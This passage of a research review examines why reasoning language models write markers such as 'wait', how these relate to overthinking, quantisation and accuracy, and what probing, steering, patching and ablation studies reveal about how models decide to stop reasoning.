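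The labels depend only on position, so a "wait" before the jump counts as a rethink even if it starts a useless detour. Most rethinks do not lead directly to the answer. Hwang and colleagues measured the largest rise in the answer's probability within 384 tokens of each rethink. In s1.1-32B, which learned to reason from about 1,000 examples, only 1.6% of rethinks were followed by a rise close to 100%. Rises above 80% were about four times as common in a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with about 800,000 examples. s1.1-32B also produced about 1.5 times as many rethinks per solved problem, so it seems to have learned to write "wait" more readily than it learned to rethink usefully.

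The researchers also found that rethinks cluster just before the jump and suggest that they may trigger it. However, the plot includes only the "wait" nearest to the jump. A frequent word will occur close to almost any point in the trace, so some clustering would appear even if "wait" had no connection with the jump. Comparing the distances with those from randomly chosen points would show whether there is more clustering than expected by chance.

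"Wait" is also more common in traces that end in a wrong answer. In the 32B distilled model, its average probability after a paragraph break was 25.8% in incorrect traces and 15.4% in correct ones. "Therefore" was less likely in incorrect traces, at 1.6% compared with 4.1%. In QwQ-32B, the largest difference was for "Alternatively", at 17.8% in incorrect traces and 7.8% in correct ones. "Wait" was not among the five words most associated with errors in that model. These averages mix easy and hard problems, so difficulty may again account for much of the pattern.

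Hwang and colleagues also compared the balance of these words with the confidence that models state when asked, and reported correlations from 0.80 to 0.99. Two of the rank correlations, 0.8286 and 0.9000, are consistent with calculations over six and five data points, respectively. The researchers probably averaged traces into a few confidence groups first, which hides most of the variation between individual traces. The correlations are weak evidence of how well the words in a single trace reveal the model's confidence.

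A word that is common in failed traces can still help the model. When Hwang and colleagues suppressed the words associated with errors, average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the distilled model and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. For s1.1-32B it rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. The suppressed words included ordinary openings such as "If" and "In", so "wait" may not be responsible for the losses. But the losses would make sense if models write error-associated words when they are having difficulty and the words sometimes help them recover.

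Qian and colleagues (2025) found that the mutual information between a model's hidden state and the answer, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, peaks at thinking words such as "wait". That makes these words promising places to apply a probe, but it doesn't show that the reasoning after them is useful. A recall comes when the model has already reached its answer, so its hidden state could carry a lot of information about the answer because there is nothing left to work out.

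### Penalising markers in quantised models

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* that aggressive quantisation makes reasoning longer and less accurate. When they used a method called AWQ to reduce the weights of the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 16 bits to 3, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0% and its average trace grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

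The researchers adjusted GPT-5's instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time, then used it to sort the errors into types. Cases in which the model reached the correct solution but didn't give it as its final answer rose from 19 to 139, or 52% of all errors. In one case, the task was to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2. The quantised model correctly found 255, then wrote "Wait, but maybe 'eight-digit' means something else?" and never finished. The category therefore includes both harmful overthinking and non-convergence.

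Lotfi and colleagues gave the original and quantised versions of a model the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token to see where quantisation changes the model. The largest differences tended to occur with markers such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and the smallest with mathematical symbols. The versions also differed most where the original model was least certain of the next token (rank correlation 0.92). At such points, markers were two to four times as likely to be among the model's 20 most probable tokens.

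This suggests how a marker could appear even when the model doesn't doubt its answer. A model can be certain of its answer and still have several plausible ways to begin the next sentence, such as "So" or "Wait". A small error in the weights may then change which word it picks, and once "Wait" is in the text, the model continues in a way that fits it. Lotfi and colleagues measured uncertainty about the next token, not belief in the answer, so their data don't show how often this happens.

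They tested the role of the words by listing 50 markers and subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the score of each one at every step:

*z*′ = *z* − λ

A penalty of 1 multiplies a marker's weight by *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37. If "Wait" has a 30% chance of coming next and the other markers have almost none, its probability falls to 0.3 × 0.37 / (0.3 × 0.37 + 0.7), or about 14%. A penalty of 4 reduces it to less than 1%. The model can still write "Wait" where the word's probability was very high before the penalty.

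Averaged over six forms of quantisation and five question sets, the penalty shortened the 1.5B model's traces by 12% to 23%, depending on λ, and accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. With 3-bit AWQ on MATH-500, errors that followed a correct solution fell from 139 to 58, while other errors rose from 126 to 136. Penalising random tokens made almost no difference, but raising the markers' scores lengthened traces by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34%. Markers therefore influence how long these models reason, as well as accompanying long reasoning.

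The 12–23% reduction comes from the 1.5B model alone, although the abstract describes it as a result across five models. Across all five, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the reductions ranged from 4.1% to 28.0% under the most aggressive quantisation and from 5.6% to 10.0% without quantisation. For these results, the researchers chose the best of eight penalties for each configuration on the same questions they used to measure accuracy, so some of the reported accuracy gains are likely due to chance.

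The choice of penalty may partly explain why the results for QwQ-32B differ between studies. Lotfi and colleagues found that the unquantised model's average accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.7% under the best penalty, but it fell by 4.6 points when Hwang and colleagues suppressed words associated with errors. The studies also used different question sets and word lists. Lotfi and colleagues selected words of hesitation by hand and left out words such as "so", which can help the model reach a conclusion. A mild penalty on hesitation may remove some idle rechecks while still allowing needed corrections, but neither experiment distinguished between these two kinds of rechecking.

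### One trace with its markers and belief curve

The following invented trace shows what an observer could learn from each signal. The model must choose the month when Earth is closest to the Sun from January (the correct answer), April, July and October. The percentages represent a probe's readings after each step.

| Step | Text | January | July | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the month when Earth is closest to the Sun. | 30% | 55% | |
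| 2 | July is hot, so it is probably July. | 15% | 75% | |
| 3 | Wait, the seasons come from the tilt of the axis. | 45% | 40% | Wait |
| 4 | The closest point comes in early January. | 95% | 3% | |
| 5 | Hmm, but January is winter in Europe. | 94% | 4% | Hmm, but |
| 6 | Let me check the southern hemisphere. | 95% | 3% | Let me check |
| 7 | It is summer there, so distance isn't the cause. | 96% | 2% | |
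| 8 | The answer is January. | 97% | 2% | |

Three of the eight steps contain markers, but only the one in step 3 begins a correction. A rule that stopped the model at its first marker would return July. A rule that stopped it at the second would return January here, but would fail on a question where the second marker began the correction. A word list can't distinguish these cases. The wording of the whole sentence helps a little, since "let me check" usually introduces a recheck, though a recheck can also find an error.

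The belief curve separates the markers better. The leading answer changes around step 3, while the probabilities hardly move at steps 5 and 6. A rule that stopped the reasoning when an answer reached 90% probability would end it after step 4 with the correct answer and save half the steps. But if July's probability had been 92% at step 2, like that of the wrong option in the Python example, the same rule would have stopped the reasoning one step before the correction.

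A high rate of markers such as "wait" over a whole trace is a reasonable sign that the model finds the question hard and is more likely than usual to be wrong. It is weak evidence that the reasoning is wasteful, because hard questions also need more reasoning. A single "wait" is even weaker evidence, since it can begin a correction, confirm a settled answer or result from a nearly arbitrary choice of the next word. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs to know whether the answer is still changing.

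## Interventions: what makes a model continue or stop

A signal in the hidden states can predict when a model will stop reasoning without influencing that decision. Suppose a state holds two numbers that both rise once the answer has settled, but the model uses only the second to compute the score of the marker that ends its reasoning. A probe that reads the first number would accurately predict when the model stops, but changing that number would not affect when it stops. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such signals epiphenomenal, meaning they are present in the activations but not causally connected to the output.

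A detector that only monitors the model can still use such a signal. But to find out why a model keeps reasoning, researchers have to change its hidden states and observe how its behaviour changes.

### Steering, patching and ablation

Huang et al. and Sheng et al. both changed the length of reasoning by steering, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found that steering along a probe's direction did no better than steering along a random one.

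The best direction for detecting a property often differs from the best direction for changing it. Suppose redundant and productive steps differ on average by 2 in one activation value and by 1 in another. Within each group, the two values vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The best linear probe divides each difference by the corresponding variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 4. It therefore relies mostly on the second value, although the groups differ more in the first.

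Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions ranging from the best probe of this kind to the plain difference between group averages. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and set the steering strength so that each direction disturbed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was never the best steering direction. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best steering directions were at least as close to the plain difference as the best probes were. They did not test redundancy.

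Kirin reports a similar problem with a signal that predicts whether an answer will be correct. In small evaluations, all seven interventions based on the signal, including three trained adapters, changed the model's output, but none changed it in the intended direction.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses it on grade-school problems to test which tokens of a written solution carry information about the answer. The same procedure can test what makes a model stop:

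1. Run the model on a problem and save its hidden states at every layer, including those just before the closing marker.
2. Run it again on the same trace, but only up to an earlier sentence end where it would normally continue.
3. At one layer, replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one from the stopping point.
4. Let the remaining layers finish their computation and see whether the model now produces the closing marker.

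If the marker's probability is 2% at the earlier point, 92% at the real stopping point and 74% after patching, the patch recovers 72 of the 90 percentage points, or 80% of the effect.

The choice of layer matters. The state after the last layer fully determines the next token's probabilities, so patching there always recovers 100% of the effect and reveals nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, warns that a patch can also transfer several correlated variables at once, or create a combination of states that never occurs in normal use.

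Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero. If a behaviour then disappears, it depended on that component. If the behaviour remains, another component may have taken over. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining the two methods and patching unrelated states as a control.

### The termination circuit

An informal blog post applies these methods to the closing marker in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K. The post first uses forced answering to find the point after which the model's answer stays correct. The median point is about 30% of the way through the trace.

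Each part of the model adds to the hidden state, so the author could estimate how much each part contributed to the closing marker's score when the model stopped. Most of the score came from MLPs, the parts of each layer that transform a token's state without using attention. The MLP in layer 27 of 28 supplied about 40%, and the eight largest contributors, which the author calls the termination circuit, supplied 71%. The marker's score stayed far too low for the model to stop, even long after the answer had settled, then jumped when the model wrote its final answer sentence.

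To find out what triggers the jump, the author inserted sentences such as "So the final answer is 723" into the middle of traces and checked whether the closing marker became the most probable next token:

| Inserted sentence | Traces in which the marker came first |
|---|---|
| The model's own correct answer, after the answer had settled | 94% |
| The same sentence, before the answer had settled | 16% |
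| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A sentence that gives no answer | 0% |

The author concludes that the circuit checks whether the answer the model has just stated matches the one it computed internally. On this account, the model overthinks because nothing makes it state its answer early, so the check comes late.

The inserted sentences are good evidence that whether the model stops depends on the value they state as well as their wording. They don't establish that the model compares this value with one held in its activations. By the time the answer has settled, the trace may already state it, so the model could be comparing the inserted sentence with earlier text.

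The late MLPs can't make the comparison alone either, because an MLP processes only one token's state. Attention must first bring in the earlier value or the result of a comparison. The MLPs may only turn a decision made in earlier layers into a high score for the marker. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that disabling as few as three attention heads could switch off checking in a small model trained on a game of combining numbers to reach a target. That model always writes its reasoning in the same format, so the result may not apply to general reasoning models.

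The blog author also ablated the four most important MLPs at sentence ends, which left the model unable to stop, although its text remained coherent. Patching the state from the real stopping point into an earlier sentence end made the model stop in about 99% of cases, whereas the best single direction recovered only about 20% of that effect. The author infers that the stopping signal involves many dimensions. But if the patch was in a late layer, its success was nearly guaranteed, and the 20% figure is weak evidence of how the model decides to stop. The weak effect of a single direction is also compatible with other teams' successful steering, because they pushed the states throughout a trace instead of trying to trigger the marker at one sentence.

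The author reports the same pattern of late MLPs on MATH-500 in Qwen3-8B and Mistral's Magistral-Small-24B. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one small model, but the work comes from one person and has not been peer reviewed. Even if the circuit controls the closing marker, the marker doesn't always end the reasoning, as Koh and colleagues found.

### Features before "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for internal features that make a model more or less likely to write "wait". They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model, the version before reasoning training. They trained a crosscoder at layer 15, an auxiliary network that represents both models' internal states with a shared set of 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time.

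A feature's contribution is the drop in the probability of "wait" when the feature is set to zero:

*m*(*j*) = *P*(wait) − *P*(wait | feature *j* = 0)

If the probability falls from 30% to 24%, the feature contributes 6 points. If it rises to 35%, the feature contributes −5 points, which means it normally suppresses the word. Testing every feature this way would take tens of thousands of runs per example, so the team estimated the contributions from gradients. They averaged these estimates over 620 traces cut just before the first "wait" and kept the 50 features that promoted the word most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

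The promoting features were mostly active on "wait" and "but" in passages of backtracking. The suppressing features were more varied, and some were active where the model restarted its reasoning or gave a final answer. The team then steered with each feature while the model looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its initial approach, mentioned unrelated knowledge, repeated that it didn't know, or concluded. Steering in the opposite direction with the feature that made it conclude made it try again. Strengthening the promoting features often just made the model repeat "wait".

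These descriptions come from a single problem. On 100 MATH-500 problems, the team steered with four features during the first 100 tokens. Three of the features suppress "wait", but steering with them lengthened the median response by 21% to 39%. Accuracy was between 79% and 84%, compared with 81% without steering. The fourth feature, which promotes "wait", lengthened responses by 45% and reduced accuracy to 61%. Making "wait" less likely doesn't necessarily shorten reasoning. The comparison didn't include steering with a random direction of the same strength, so some of the extra length may come from disturbing the activations at all, rather than from these particular features.

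Features that seem to represent reasoning may only represent words typical of it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This activated 45% to 90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features they examined, another language model could write non-reasoning text that activated the features, or paraphrase reasoning so that they stayed inactive.

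Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, which is that training penalises the use of many features at once and so favours a stable cue such as "wait" over the many forms that reasoning can take. Troitskii and colleagues used a different method and chose features for their effect on "wait", so the criticism doesn't affect their claim that the features influence the word. But the criticism does make it risky to treat a feature that is active on "wait" as a sign of real rechecking.

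### A backtracking direction from the base model

The tendency to backtrack may build on something present before reasoning training. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the same pair of models as Troitskii and colleagues. They ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on traces written by the reasoning model and recorded the base model's states at layer 10 shortly before each backtracking sentence. They then subtracted the average state over all the traces to get a steering direction.

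Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not. A direction computed from the reasoning model's own states was similar (cosine similarity about 0.74) and also increased these words only in the reasoning model. Ward and colleagues conclude that training taught the model to use an existing representation in a new way.

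The direction worked best when Ward and colleagues computed it from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking sentence, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The logit lens showed that the direction doesn't directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but", so it seems to affect something that happens before the model chooses the word. In an online summary of the work, they report testing whether the direction represents uncertainty, but they got no clear result.

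The direction is a poor detector of backtracking. It is present in most of the trace, including many places without backtracking, and is sometimes absent where backtracking occurs. So a direction can influence a behaviour without predicting when it will happen. Random noise also increased the number of "wait" tokens, though by much less. The study tested only one reasoning model. It also relied mainly on word counts, which don't show how often the model actually backtracked.

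### Conflict with a first guess

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that models recheck because their reasoning contradicts an early guess. For example, DeepSeek-R1 tends to guess that "strawberry" has two r's if it must answer immediately. When it counts the letters, it gets three, but then continues with "Wait, but I think I might be making a mistake here".

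The team measured the guess by sampling 64 immediate answers per question, using several prompts that skip the reasoning. They calculated how far these answers were from the answer the model gave after reasoning. Reasoning traces were 15% to 43% longer for the half of the questions with the larger disagreement, across three models and five sets of letter-counting, logic and mathematics questions.

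Difficulty could produce the same pattern. Dang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the model took about as many tokens to reach its first answer whether the disagreement was large or small. But on AIME they measure disagreement by numerical distance. If the guesses are usually small, a problem with a large answer will show a large disagreement simply because its answer is large.

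In the first counterfactual test, the researchers delete the question from the prompt as soon as the 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reaches an answer, then let the model continue from its own reasoning. They calculate the fractional reduction in the text after the first answer as (*L* − *L*′) / (*L* − *P*), where *L* is the normal output length, *L*′ is the length after removal and *P* is the position of the first answer.

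| Question set | Normal length (tokens) | Length after removal | Reduction in later text | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 541 | 453 | 31% | 93.8%, 93.2% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 1,082 | 782 | 36% | 73.4%, 72.9% |
| KnowLogic | 6,321 | 5,858 | 33% | 27.2%, 29.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 10,796 | 7,706 | 54% | 63.3%, 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 13,429 | 10,303 | 34% | 36.7%, 46.7% |

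Removing the question removes the source of the guess, but it also removes what a model needs to start the problem again. A model that rechecks out of habit would therefore probably write less too. The AIME accuracy gains amount to one and three problems, and Dang and colleagues attribute them largely to traces that no longer get stuck in repetition.

The Chinese letter-counting questions allow a more specific comparison, between the half where the guess was close to the final answer and the half where it was further away. Assuming the first answer comes at about the same point in both halves, removal shortened the later text by roughly 30% in the first half and 40% in the second. The conflict explanation predicts this difference, although endless repetition in the half with the more distant guesses might account for some of it.

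The second test changes the guess itself. Dang and colleagues trained the 14B model on 50 rewordings of a statement about each test word, such as "There are 3 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'." Training on false statements about words the model had guessed well lengthened its reasoning from 356 to 455 tokens, compared with training on false statements about other words. Training on true statements about words it had guessed badly shortened its reasoning from 601 to 412 tokens, compared with training on true statements about other words. This is stronger evidence because the question stays unchanged and available. But the token counts cover the whole trace, including the reasoning before the first answer, so the training may also have changed how the model reached that answer.

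Attention might explain how an early guess continues to matter. In layers 21 to 30, tokens that begin a reflection attended to the question more than four times as much as other tokens did. The main text reports the same trend in other layers, but an appendix reports no markedly high attention to the question in those layers. A probe also recovered the most common guess with 85% accuracy from the question's hidden states and 72% accuracy from the states just before a reflection.

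The results differ under forced answering, where the model is interrupted and made to answer. In 100 examples where the guess was 2 and the correct answer was 3, the guess had on average no visible influence on the forced answer once the model had spelled out the word. Any remaining conflict would therefore have to affect the decision to recheck without affecting that answer, so a detector based only on the current answer would miss it.

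### A late check, a conflict or a habit

If a model overthinks only because it states its answer late, as the late-check explanation holds, it should stop soon after stating it. The conflict and habit explanations don't predict this. In the Chinese letter-counting test, however, the first answer came after 245 of 1,082 tokens on average. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens came after the first candidate answer and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. A late statement can't explain the text after the first answer, unless the check responds only to a formal final sentence and not to answers stated in passing.

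The results from inserting sentences and training on false statements are evidence that the model doesn't recheck purely out of habit. If it rechecked regardless of the answer's value, whether it stopped should not depend on which number was inserted or on what it had learned about a particular word. But these results don't distinguish the late-check explanation from the conflict explanation. If the model compares its stated answer with an internal value that a wrong first guess affects, the conflict could make the check fail. Inserting the correct final sentence into traces with good and bad first guesses would test this. If the two explanations describe one mechanism, the model should stop less often after a bad first guess.

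Neither explains why DeepSeek-R1 rechecks 2 + 3, since the model almost certainly guesses 5 immediately and states it early in the trace. Dang and colleagues also found that models sometimes reflect even when the guess agrees with the result. A learned habit fits these cases best. *First Try Matters* reports that most later reflections leave the answer unchanged and that usually fewer than 2% correct an error. Training may still encourage these reflections. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that including reflections in training data makes a model's first attempt more accurate, and Dang and colleagues suggest that rewarding only correct final answers may promote repeated checking.

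Many of the other results fit all three explanations, including the finding that answers settle long before the end of a trace. The effects of the backtracking direction, the reasoning-strength direction and the thinking-budget layers that Du and colleagues identified also fit all three, because these interventions show ways to change how much a model reasons or rechecks without showing what normally causes it to continue. The causes may also differ between models. The evidence for the late check comes mainly from a 1.7B model, and the causal evidence for conflict comes from a 14B model. None of these studies tests all three explanations on the same traces.
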